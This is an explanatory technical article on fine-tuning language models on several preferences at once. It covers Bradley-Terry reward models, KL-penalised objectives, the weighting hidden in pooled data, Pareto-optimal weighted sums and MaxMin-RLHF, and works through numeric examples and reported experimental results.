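# Fine-tuning language models on several preferences at once: max-min games, distance methods and the assumption of transitive preferences

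## What does it mean to fine-tune a language model on several preferences at once?

Preference fine-tuning adjusts a language model that can already write fluent text and follow instructions. Developers collect judgements about which of the model's answers are better, usually from people and sometimes from another language model, and train it to give more answers of the better sort. Fine-tuning on several preferences at once means doing this when "better" has more than one meaning. An answer can be more helpful than another but too long, or it can please one group of users and annoy another. The developer then needs a rule for trading one standard against another.

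### From comparisons to a trained model

A prompt, written x, is the text that a user gives the model, and a response, written y, is the whole text that the model returns. The same prompt can produce different responses because the model samples its words at random. We can therefore describe a language model as a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses. Researchers call this rule a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions and receives numerical rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that the standard version of reinforcement learning for language models is much simpler than the general one, because the complete response counts as a single action and earns a single reward, and then the episode ends.

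Most of the human data consists of pairwise comparisons. A labeller reads a prompt with two responses and picks the better one, which is often easier than writing a good response.

Response X beats response Y if labellers pick X over Y more than half the time. Preferences are transitive if X beats Z whenever X beats Y and Y beats Z. Otherwise they are cyclic, or intransitive, as when X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X.

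The method of training a model on comparisons goes back at least to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Most later work starts from the version that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They built OpenAI's InstructGPT models with a team of about 40 contractors, in three steps.

1. Supervised fine-tuning. The model learned to imitate good responses that labellers had written, on about 13,000 prompts.
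2. Reward modelling. For 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine responses each. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons, so the data piled up quickly. A second network, the reward model, learned from these comparisons to output one number for any prompt and response.
3. Reinforcement learning. On 31,000 prompts the model generated responses, the reward model scored them, and the training algorithm shifted probability towards responses with high scores.

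The whole sequence is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Lambert describes RLHF as of 2026 as one part of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Preference data matters most for tasks whose answers can't be checked in this way.

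### The Bradley–Terry model

The reward model needs an assumption that links scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a labeller picks y₁ over y₂ is

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)).

Here r(x,y) is the score of response y, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic curve. Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be picked, while a response that leads by 1 has a 73% chance and one that leads by 2 has an 88% chance. Training fits the scores to make the observed choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)), where y_w is the response the labeller picked and y_l is the one they rejected. The loss on a pair is 0.31 when y_w leads by 1 and 1.31 when it trails by 1.

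The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding 5 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves each prediction unchanged, so no number of comparisons can determine where zero lies on the scale. The amount added can also vary from prompt to prompt. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) treat two reward functions that differ only in this way as equivalent, and show that they also lead to the same optimal policy.

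In practice, someone has to choose the zero point of a reward. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the labellers' own demonstrations scored 0 on average. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, assume for their theory that the average reward under some fixed baseline policy is a known constant. The choice matters little with a single reward, but with several, any method that compares two rewards to find the lower one gives a result that depends on where each zero is set.

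### Staying close to the reference policy

A reward model is only reliable on text that resembles its training data. If the algorithm pursued the score alone, the policy could drift towards strange responses that the reward model happens to overrate. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for distance from a reference policy π_ref, normally the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning:

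maximise over π: E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)).

The first term is the average reward over prompts and responses sampled from π. The second is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's own responses. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as π puts probability on responses that π_ref rarely gives. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. Developers can hold β constant or vary it during training to keep the divergence at a chosen level, an option already present in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*.

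This problem has an exact solution, and much of the theory of multi-objective fine-tuning rests on it:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. π(y|x) is therefore proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(r(x,y)/β), which is the probability of the response under the reference policy multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

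Suppose the reference gives two responses equal probability and their rewards are 1 and 0. With β = 1, the optimal policy gives the better response a probability of about 73%. This rises to about 88% with β = 0.5 and to more than 99.99% with β = 0.1. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the policy, because it multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor.

Developers cannot compute the optimum directly from the formula, because computing Z(x) would require summing over every possible text. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, rearranges the formula to express the reward as β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry difference, so developers can train the policy on the comparisons with an ordinary classification loss, without a separate reward model or reinforcement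 learning.

### Two things that "objective" can mean

Everything so far assumes a single r, but the criteria for judging a response can conflict. Ouyang and colleagues note this in their InstructGPT paper, giving the example of a user who asks for something harmful. They put helpfulness first during training, then asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, and because most comparisons went to a single labeller, much of the disagreement never appeared in the data. The researchers accept that no training process can align a system to everyone's preferences at once.

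Later work splits the single preference into several objectives, each a standard for comparing responses. Papers use the word "objective" for two different things.

Each preference often concerns one quality of the response. In *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained on 10,000 examples from BeaverTails, a dataset with separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness. The response preferred for helpfulness may not be the one preferred for harmlessness. Xiong and Singh argue that people find it easier to say which of two essays is clearer, or more novel, than which is better overall. In *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025) apply the same idea to models that propose drug molecules, which chemists also judge on several criteria.

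In other work, each objective represents the preferences of a group of users. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) gives each group its own preference distribution. In its demonstration with IMDB film reviews, the majority cares almost only about positive sentiment, and the minority almost only about conciseness.

The same mathematics applies whether objective i is a quality, such as brevity, or a group of people, such as those who like brevity. In both cases, the objective has its own comparisons, which yield its own Bradley–Terry reward, r_i. Xiong and Singh therefore treat earlier work on groups as a special case of the multi-objective problem. They then combine the two cases by considering several groups that weigh the same qualities differently.

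Scoring a response on a quality such as brevity differs from scoring it for a group of people, even when the formulas are the same. A low score on brevity is a flaw in a product, but a low score for a group means that some people get a worse service, and the weight on that group's reward is a judgement about how much those people count. A developer can also ask labellers about brevity directly, but may have no record of which group each labeller belongs to. Chakraborty and colleagues have to infer the groups from the comparisons.

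### Reward vectors, Pareto-optimality and weighted sums

With several objectives a response no longer has a score. It has a reward vector, the list of its scores on each objective. A policy has one as well, made up of its average scores. Take one prompt, two objectives and three possible responses:

| Response | Objective 1 | Objective 2 | Weighted sum, weights (0.5, 0.5) | Weighted sum, weights (0.75, 0.25) |
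|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Suppose policy A is perfect on the first objective and worthless on the second, policy B is the reverse, and policy C is decent on both. Their score vectors alone don't determine which is best. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes the one comparison that needs no further information. One vector dominates another if it is at least as high on every objective and strictly higher on at least one. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it, so any gain on one objective requires a loss on another. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) uses the same definition for language models.

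None of A, B and C dominates another. C would dominate a fourth response at (0.5, 0.4), since C is better on both scores. C also dominates a policy that tosses a coin between A and B, which averages (0.5, 0.5). Removing the dominated options leaves a set called the Pareto front, and dominance doesn't rank the options within it.

Linear scalarisation ranks the options by combining the objectives into one reward, r_w = w₁r₁ + … + w_m r_m. The developer chooses fixed weights w₁, …, w_m that are not negative and add up to 1, and can then use any single-reward method. In the example, if w is the weight on the first objective, A scores w, B scores 1 − w, and C scores 0.6 whatever w is. So A ranks first when w is above 0.6, B when it is below 0.4, and C in between. If every weight is positive, the top-ranked option is Pareto-optimal, because any option that dominated it would have a larger weighted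 sum.

The KL penalty keeps the policy from putting all its probability on C. Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C equal probability, the weights are equal and β = 0.1. The closed-form optimum then gives C about 58% and the other two about 21% each, for a reward vector of roughly (0.56, 0.56). This is slightly worse than C on both objectives because the penalty keeps the policy near the reference. Xiong and Singh subtract the same penalty from every entry of the policy's reward vector. Under these penalised rewards, the regularised optimum is Pareto-optimal again.

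Linearity also lets a developer who has trained one model per objective apply new weights on the objectives without further training, by combining the models' probabilities as they generate text. Let π_i be the optimal policy for objective i alone, with the same β and the same reference. Because the exponential of a sum is a product and the weights add up to 1, the optimal policy for r_w is proportional to π₁(y|x)^w₁ · … · π_m(y|x)^w_m, an observation that Xiong and Singh credit to Shi and colleagues.

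Other methods for optimizing a weighted combination of objectives differ mainly in where they combine them. Zhou and colleagues extend DPO to weighted sums and train one model for each of many weight vectors, so that the models together approximate the Pareto front. A method called rewarded soups trains a separate expert for each objective and averages the experts' parameters. Ghari and colleagues train the experts for a few steps, merge them, and start again from the merged model.

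*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) finds that most studies in the field still reduce the rewards to one number, using fixed weights, weights that change during training, or a non-linear formula. Fixed weights remain the common starting point, but choosing them is harder than it looks. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who considers helpfulness three times as important as harmlessness and asks for weights of (0.75, 0.25). The resulting model may still behave differently from what the user had in mind. In the example, those weights select A, which scores zero on the second objective.

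## Why not average the objectives into one reward?

A developer who sets weights of 0.75 and 0.25 chooses the trade-off deliberately, but much preference training averages objectives without anyone choosing the weights. This happens when a developer combines comparisons from different people, or comparisons made by different standards, into one dataset and fits a single reward model to it.

### The weights hidden in pooled data

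Suppose group u supplies a share η(u) of the comparisons and picks y₁ over y₂ with probability p_u. In the pooled data, y₁ then wins with frequency

p* = Σ_u η(u)·p_u.

Let q be the reward model's predicted chance that y₁ wins. The average cross-entropy loss on this pair is −p*·log q − (1 − p*)·log(1 − q). Its derivative, −p*/q + (1 − p*)/(1 − q), is zero only at q = p*, so the best prediction is the population-weighted mean of the groups' preferences. If 80% of the comparisons come from people who pick y₁ nine times in ten, and 20% from people who pick it one time in ten, the model learns a probability of 74%, which matches neither group.

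Chakraborty and colleagues prove this for any number of groups, assuming that the reward model can match the mean on every pair at once, which Bradley–Terry scores often can't do. For example, the 80% majority might score three responses 2, 0 and −2, while the minority scores them −2, 0 and 2. In the pooled data, the first beats the second 73% of the time, the second beats the third 73% of the time, and the first beats the third 79% of the time. But Bradley–Terry scores that reproduce the two 73% figures would predict that the first beats the third 88% of the time.

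The fit still gets each response's average win rate right. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to r(y) to zero gives

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y beats z),

where z is a response drawn at random from those in the comparisons. The left side rises with r(y), so the learned scores rank responses in the order of the right side. That quantity is the Borda count, an old voting rule, and it depends on which other responses happen to be in the data. The proof also lets every response have its own free score. With a reward that is linear in fixed features, the fit can even rank one response above another that every single annotator prefers to it.

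Averaging probabilities also discards how much people care. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for poorer students, but a minority badly needs to know about it. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from the information and 20% gain 20. Users gain 3.2 units on average, but the information loses 80% of its comparisons, so training suppresses it. The paper proves that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone.

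They found the same blending when the data combined preferences about different qualities instead of preferences from different groups. Half of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset is labelled for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 52.4% of the prompts, the harmlessness model on 3.7%, and the pooled model on 25.1%, a rate nobody had chosen.

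### The impossibility result for a single reward

Chakraborty and colleagues put a lower bound on the harm to a group. They assume that rewards are linear: r(x,y) is the inner product of φ, a learned list of weights, and ψ(x,y), a fixed list of numerical features of the prompt and response. Let φ* be the weights that fit the pooled data and φ_u those that fit group u alone. Their Lemma 1 is

‖φ* − φ_u‖ ≥ ε·(1 − η(u)) / (4D).

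D is an upper limit on the length of the feature list ψ, and η(u) is group u's share of the data, as before. The diversity gap ε measures how unusual group u is. For another group j, it is the total variation distance between the preferences of u and j, minus the largest distance between j and any group other than u. Total variation distance ranges from 0 for identical preferences to 1 for completely opposed ones.

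The bound is informative only if ε is positive, meaning that u lies farther from j than every other group does. With two groups, ε is the distance between them, so any disagreement makes it positive. With three groups on a line, the middle one is not the farthest from either of the others. The lemma then gives no guarantee about the middle group, although pooling can serve it badly too.

Theorem 1 carries the mismatch over to the trained policy. Group u's alignment gap is the KL-penalised reward it would get from a policy trained for it alone, minus what it gets from the policy trained on the pooled reward, with both measured by the group's own reward. The theorem states that

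gap ≥ λ·ε·(1 − η(u)) / (64·β²·L·D²).

Here λ is the smallest eigenvalue of ΨᵀΨ, a matrix built from the features, and λ is large when the features vary in every direction. β is the strength of the KL penalty. L is 1/c, where c is the minimum probability of any response. The bound grows as the group's share shrinks, as its preferences become more unusual, and as the KL penalty weakens, because the policy can then optimize the wrong reward further.

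The constant in the bound is not reliable. One step of the proof substitutes Lemma 1 into a squared distance without squaring ε·(1 − η(u)), and an earlier step fails to square L. Both corrections make the bound smaller. The qualitative conclusion does not depend on either step, because a KL-penalised objective has exactly one optimal policy, so any other policy leaves the group with a positive gap.

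No single policy can be best for two groups that want different things, however fair the compromise. The impossibility result is therefore not an argument against weighted sums in particular. The specific problem with pooling is that it weights each group by its share of the comparisons, which may only reflect who signed up to label.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested pooling on two models. In the first experiment, they trained GPT-2 to write film reviews, using preferences generated by a sentiment classifier and a length count. Of these preferences, 80% favoured positive sentiment and 20% favoured brevity. The trained model wrote very positive reviews but did not keep them short.

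For the second they used Tulu2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and had GPT-4 play the users. One group wanted answers that an elementary school student could follow, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand. The team varied the ratio of the groups and measured how often a single reward model predicted each group's choices:

| Ratio of groups | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, minority |
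|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.42 |

Most of the damage occurs by a ratio of 2:1, when the reward model predicts the minority's choices slightly less accurately than chance. Further imbalance doesn't improve its predictions for the majority. After reinforcement learning at 10:1, GPT-4 judged the trained model's answers better than the original model's only 45% of the time by the minority's standard, so training had left that group worse off. The comparison used 50 prompts. The researchers picked groups with opposite tastes, so the results show how pooling fails but don't measure how often real user groups conflict this sharply.

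### Weighted sums with chosen weights

If developers know which objective each comparison belongs to, they can keep the objectives separate and choose the weights themselves. The most direct method, multi-objective RLHF, trains one reward model per objective and runs reinforcement learning on a weighted sum of their scores. The weights are fixed during training, so changing them requires another reinforcement learning run.

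Zhou and colleagues removed the reinforcement learning with their extension of DPO, called MODPO. With two objectives, they first train an ordinary reward model r₂ for the second. They then train the policy on the comparisons for the first, with the loss

−log σ( [β·Δ − w₂·(r₂(x,y_w) − r₂(x,y_l))] / w₁ ).

Δ is the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) for the preferred response minus the same log-ratio for the rejected one. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0 this is the DPO loss. With other weights, the term in r₂ shifts the target. Suppose the labellers judged y_w more helpful than y_l, but r₂ scores it as more harmful. The term in r₂ then already raises the value inside σ, so training pushes the policy less strongly towards y_w, and the policy may end up favouring y_l. Zhou and colleagues prove that the loss has the same optimum as multi-objective RLHF, and they needed about a third as much computation as that method.

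Two other methods train one model per objective and combine the models afterwards. Rewarded soups averages their parameters, θ = w₁θ₁ + … + w_mθ_m, which takes almost no compute. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* that the optimal policy for the weighted reward is not always one of these averages.

Their own method, multi-objective decoding (MOD), combines probabilities instead, using the product rule given earlier:

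π(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x)^w₁ · … · π_m(y|x)^w_m.

In the A/B/C example, with β = 0.1 and a uniform reference, the specialist for objective 1 gives A 98% and the specialist for objective 2 gives B 98%. Both give C under 2%, so choosing between them by coin toss would almost never produce C. Their product with equal weights gives C 58%, the same as training on the combined reward, because A and B each have a much lower probability than C under one of the specialists.

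The rule is exact for whole responses, but Shi and colleagues apply it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, which is an approximation. All the specialist models have to run at once. With three equally weighted objectives, MOD's overall reward was 12.8% higher than that of rewarded soups. MOD did worse than multi-objective RLHF, which takes more compute, when trading harmlessness against humour. The weights can also be negative. With weights of 5 on helpfulness and −4 on harmlessness, the combined model gave advice on arson.

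| Method | What it combines | Training needed | To change the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-objective RLHF | Rewards | One run per set of weights | Train again |
| MODPO | Rewards, inside the DPO loss | One run per set of weights | Train again |
| Rewarded soups | Parameters | One run per objective | Average again |
| MOD | Probabilities | One run per objective | Change the exponents |

More recent work with known weights mostly tries to reduce these drawbacks or cover the trade-offs more evenly. Ghari and colleagues show that two older methods are extreme cases of their train-and-merge cycle. Merging after every step amounts to training on the combined reward, and merging once at the end gives rewarded soups. Kim and colleagues look for a small portfolio of policies that can serve every set of weights, and *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) trains a single model that takes the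 weights as an input. Evenly spaced weights can produce policies that bunch together on the Pareto front, so *SURF* (2026) adjusts the weights to spread the policies out.

### Can a weighted sum reach a fair policy?

A common criticism of all these methods is that they can't select some good compromises, whatever the weights. If C's scores in the example drop from (0.6, 0.6) to (0.4, 0.4), neither A nor B dominates C, and C is still the only response that scores above zero on both objectives. But no weights select C, because its weighted sum is always 0.4, while the better of A and B always has at least 0.5.

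*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) argues in general terms that linear scalarisation, which maximises a weighted sum of the objectives, cannot recover policies in non-convex regions of the Pareto front. *ParetoHqD* (2025) makes the same argument about individual responses in a training set, and *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) gives an example with three fixed decision rules, only two of which a weighted sum can find. These examples are correct, but each involves choosing from a fixed list of options.

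A language model can randomise. If it gives A half the time and B half the time, its reward vector is (0.5, 0.5), which dominates the lowered C. Average reward is linear in the probabilities, so mixing two policies in any proportion mixes their reward vectors in the same proportion. The attainable vectors therefore form a convex set. We can draw a flat surface (a line, with two objectives) through any Pareto-optimal point of a convex set so that the whole set lies on one side. The direction perpendicular to the surface gives the weights, and the point maximises the sum of the rewards with those weights.

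*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that, in reinforcement learning with finitely many states and actions, the policies that maximise some weighted sum with all weights positive are exactly the Pareto-optimal ones, provided policies can randomise. A weighted sum can miss some Pareto-optimal policies if policies must be deterministic. *Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this result for language models, assuming that the model can represent every distribution over responses and that training reaches the optimum. Its experiments found convex Pareto fronts, as the theory predicts.

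Qiu and colleagues also point out a practical weakness. If only A and B exist, equal weights give every mixture of them the same total, so the optimiser may return any of them. The KL penalty removes these ties because the penalised objective has a single optimum for each set of weights. The main argument still holds with the penalty, because the divergence of a mixture is at most the weighted average of its components' divergences.

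One remaining objection is that real networks may not meet the assumptions. *A Tale of Two Problems* (2026) reports that weighted sums explored the Pareto front irregularly in a language-model task, and attributes this to the non-convexity of the networks. This is an optimisation problem, and a non-linear formula can have the same problem or make it worse. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that every non-linear replacement for the weighted sum it tried in PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, made training unstable.

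The other objection is that averages don't show whether individual answers are acceptable. A policy that is helpful but harmful in half its answers, and harmless but useless in the rest, may have an acceptable reward vector without ever giving an acceptable answer. A developer who wants every response to meet both standards has to put that requirement into the reward itself, because changing the weights on the averages won't enforce it.

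### The weights that nobody knows in advance

Suitable weights exist, but the developer has to find them. In the original example, where C scores (0.6, 0.6), weights of 0.8 and 0.2 select A, as 0.75 and 0.25 did. The KL penalty at β = 0.1 makes the result only slightly less extreme, with a reward vector of about (0.95, 0.07).

Equal weights aren't a safe default either. Under the Bradley–Terry model, scores lie further apart when labellers choose more consistently. Suppose labellers agree more about the first objective and its scores double. A now scores (2, 0) and C scores (1.2, 0.6), so equal weights give A an average of 1 and C an average of 0.9. A now beats the compromise, C, even though the responses and the weights haven't changed.

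Some methods change the weights during training or generation. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* computes the combination of objectives during training, looking for updates that improve all of them until no such update is left. This moves the model towards the Pareto front but not to any particular point on it, and A is also on the front. *MATO* (2026) adjusts the weights while the model generates text. It raises the weights of objectives that the text so far meets poorly, and limits how far the weights can move from the user's choice.

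With fixed weights, a developer who wants C has to know to set the first weight between 0.4 and 0.6. Those limits depend on the reward vectors of A, B and C, and with a real model the developer can find out which reward vectors are attainable only by training policies and measuring their rewards.

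## How does a max-min game protect the worst-served objective?

If the weights are fixed before training, the developer has to guess which ones will lead to an acceptable compromise. A max-min method instead makes the lowest of the objectives' values as high as possible, and the weights are set during training.

Chakraborty and colleagues proposed this goal for RLHF after proving their impossibility result for a single reward. Their method, MaxMin-RLHF, looks for the policy that solves

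maximise over π: (min over groups u of E[r_u(x,y)]) − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref).

E[r_u(x,y)] is the average reward that group u's reward model assigns to the policy's responses. The KL penalty is the same for every group, so we can subtract it before or after taking the minimum with the same result.

The goal comes from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Its egalitarian rule ranks outcomes by the utility of the worst-off person, so gains for anyone else don't affect the ranking. Halpern and colleagues show how this differs from averaging with an example in which one response gives everybody a utility of 2, while another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but the egalitarian rule ranks the first response higher because its minimum is 2 rather than 1. The same rule applies when the objectives are qualities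 such as helpfulness and brevity, although "worst-off" then refers to a quality of the answer rather than a person.

### Turning the minimum into a game

For any numbers a₁, …, a_m,

min over u of a_u = min over w of Σ_u w_u·a_u,

where w ranges over the simplex, the set of all lists of non-negative weights that add up to 1. A weighted average can't fall below its smallest entry, and it equals that entry when the entry has all the weight. The max-min problem is therefore a game with the payoff

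L(π, w) = Σ_u w_u·E[r_u(x,y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref).

One player chooses the policy π to make L high. An imaginary opponent, the adversary, chooses the weights w to make L low.

With the policy fixed, L is linear in the weights. With the weights fixed, the reward part is linear in the policy's probabilities, and subtracting the KL divergence, which is convex, makes L concave. Both players choose from convex, closed and bounded sets, as long as there are finitely many possible responses. The minimax theorem then applies, so the order of the two players doesn't matter:

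max over π, min over w of L(π, w) = min over w, max over π of L(π, w).

This helps because the inner problem on the right is the KL-penalised weighted sum, which we have already solved exactly. Its maximum value is the average over prompts of β·log Z_w(x), where Z_w(x) is the normalising sum for the combined reward. This average is convex in the weights, and there is only one weight per objective. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) derives the same reduction for a game played while the model generates text.

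The max-min policy is therefore a weighted-sum policy whose weights the adversary chooses. At the solution, every objective with a positive weight has the same average reward, and no objective has a lower one. If two positively weighted objectives had different average rewards, the adversary could lower the payoff by moving weight to the one with the lower reward.

In the A/B/C example, A scores (1, 0), B scores (0, 1) and C scores (0.6, 0.6). Without the KL penalty, if the first objective has weight w, the best available weighted sum is the largest of w, 1 − w and 0.6. The adversary can lower this to 0.6, but no further, by choosing any w from 0.4 to 0.6. Without the game, a developer would have had to know this range in advance. The policy's best reply is C, which guarantees 0.6 on both objectives. With β = 0.1 and a uniform reference, the adversary's only optimal choice is equal weights,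 and C gets 58% probability, as it did under equal weights before.

### How MaxMin-RLHF trains a model

The game needs a reward model for each group, but developers often don't know which rater belongs to which group. Chakraborty and colleagues infer the groups with expectation-maximisation (EM), a method that alternates between guessing hidden labels and refitting a model to the guesses. The whole procedure has two loops:

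1. Assign each rater to the reward model that makes the rater's choices most probable.
2. Refit each reward model on the comparisons from its own raters, using the Bradley–Terry loss. Repeat steps 1 and 2 until they converge.
3. Estimate the average reward that the current policy earns from each reward model, and select the group with the lowest.
4. Update the policy towards that group's reward, less the KL penalty, with PPO. Return to step 3.

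Suppose a rater has made three choices. The first reward model gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, for a product of 0.50. The second gives them 0.3, 0.4 and 0.2, for a product of 0.02. The rater therefore joins the first cluster. The clustering is "hard" because each rater belongs wholly to one cluster. The developer has to choose the number of clusters beforehand and needs enough choices from each rater to tell the clusters apart.

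In steps 3 and 4, the adversary puts all its weight on one group at a time. A policy that drifts towards A falls behind on the second objective, so the next updates push it back. Over many updates, each group's share of the updates acts as its weight. Large updates can make the policy swing between groups instead of settling, and Chakraborty and colleagues don't prove that the loop converges.

### Results with simulated raters

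On the film reviews, where a single reward had produced positive but long texts, GPT-2 trained with MaxMin-RLHF wrote reviews that were both positive and short. The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B and three pairs of opposed tastes:

- P1: answers for an elementary school student or for a PhD student, as before.
- P2: concise answers, or very informative ones with all the background.
- P3: friendly and funny answers, or unfriendly ones.

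GPT-4 again simulated the raters, following a one-sentence description of each taste. Each group had 40 simulated users, 30 for training and 10 for testing. After four iterations, the EM algorithm had assigned all 60 training users from two groups to the correct group. GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B on 50 test prompts. The baselines were policies trained on a single reward model, with the two groups mixed in different ratios. The table gives the win rates in per cent, with the minority's taste second in each pair.

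| Training | P1 simple | P1 expert | P2 concise | P2 informative | P3 friendly | P3 unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.50 | 60.00 | 54.50 | 56.00 | 57.78 | 55.56 |
| Single reward, 1:1 | 56.00 | 51.97 | 53.73 | 54.00 | 55.85 | 52.62 |
| Single reward, 2:1 | 57.78 | 44.00 | 55.55 | 51.72 | 55.56 | 48.89 |
| Single reward, 6:1 | 54.81 | 48.00 | 52.14 | 49.40 | 58.06 | 46.67 |
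| Single reward, 10:1 | 55.11 | 45.08 | 53.96 | 45.98 | 56.00 | 45.00 |

In all three pairs, MaxMin-RLHF gave the minority a higher win rate than any baseline. The majority's win rate was within about 1 point of the highest that any baseline gave it.

The comparison with the 10:1 baseline exaggerates the benefit, though. Chakraborty and colleagues describe an even split of users for their own method, so the 1:1 row is the closest match. Against that row, the second group gains 8 points on P1, 2 on P2 and 3 on P3. With 50 prompts, the standard error of a single win rate is about 7 points, so only the consistent direction of these gains is meaningful evidence.

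GPT-4 also supplied the training preferences and judged the answers, and no human group took part. The experiment therefore tests whether the method can satisfy two instructions as GPT-4 understands them. On P3, the trained model beat the original on both friendliness and unfriendliness, although one answer can hardly be both. Some of that gain may come from answers that were better in ways both simulated groups rewarded.

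### Scores without a common zero

The main objection to max-min training is that it compares scores that may not be comparable. Add 1 to every score on the second objective in the A/B/C example. The Bradley–Terry predictions stay the same, but the max-min answer changes from C to A:

| Response | Original scores | Lowest | Scores after adding 1 | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0 | (1, 1) | 1 |
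| B | (0, 1) | 0 | (0, 2) | 0 |
| C | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.6 | (0.6, 1.6) | 0.6 |

The rule meant to protect the second objective now selects the response that serves that objective worst. If we add 0.5 instead of 1, the best policy gives A and C half the time each. Changing the constant moves the best policy along the Pareto front, just as changing the weights did. A weighted sum with fixed weights doesn't have this problem, because the constant raises every policy's total by the same amount.

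The max-min policy also depends on the units of the scores. Doubling the scores on the first objective makes that objective look better served, so the policy moves away from A and gives C 62.5% and B 37.5%. With equal weights, the same doubling had moved the choice to A.

Developers can make the scores comparable in several ways, but each requires a choice that the comparisons don't determine. One way is to subtract the reference policy's average score from each objective, in line with Xiong and Singh's assumption of a known baseline. Any added constant then cancels, and the rule maximises the smallest improvement over the reference. However, a group that the reference serves well then starts level with a group that it serves badly, which some would consider unfair. Developers also still have to choose the units for each objective's scores.

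Putting every objective on the same fixed range sets both its zero and its unit. Much of the welfare theory that Halpern and colleagues survey assumes that every rater's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a developer can impose this by rescaling each objective so that its worst response scores 0 and its best scores 1. The max-min policy then depends on which responses are the best and worst. For example, adding a response D that nobody would want, with scores of (0, −1), changes A's rescaled second score from 0 to 0.5 and C's from 0.6 to 0.8, and the max-min policy becomes 71% C and 29% A. Rescaling also treats every group as having the same amount at stake, even if one of them barely cares.

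Another option is to compare each group's score with the best score that group could get. In the example, A falls short of the two best scores by (0, 1), B by (1, 0) and C by (0.4, 0.4). These shortfalls stay the same whatever constant we add, so minimising the largest shortfall always selects C.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, use a ratio in place of a difference. They divide the average utility of the best fixed policy for a group by the average utility that the group actually gets, and call the result the group's distortion. Their algorithm bounds this ratio for every group at once, including groups that overlap. With enough data the bound approaches

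(b/2)·(e^b + 1)/(e^b − 1),

where b measures how reliably people choose the response they value more. The bound is 1.31 for b = 2 and 2.53 for b = 5. It grows because very consistent choices reveal the order of someone's preferences but little about their strength. In a test with human ratings of four coffees, the worst group's distortion averaged 1.08, against 1.28 for a method that gave everyone the same policy.

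This guarantee is stronger than a max-min one, since a max-min policy may leave groups above the minimum far from their own best. But it relies on the system knowing each user's groups and answering different groups differently, because a single policy can't come close to the best for both of two groups with opposite tastes. The method also assumes utilities between 0 and 1, because adding a constant to utilities changes their ratio.

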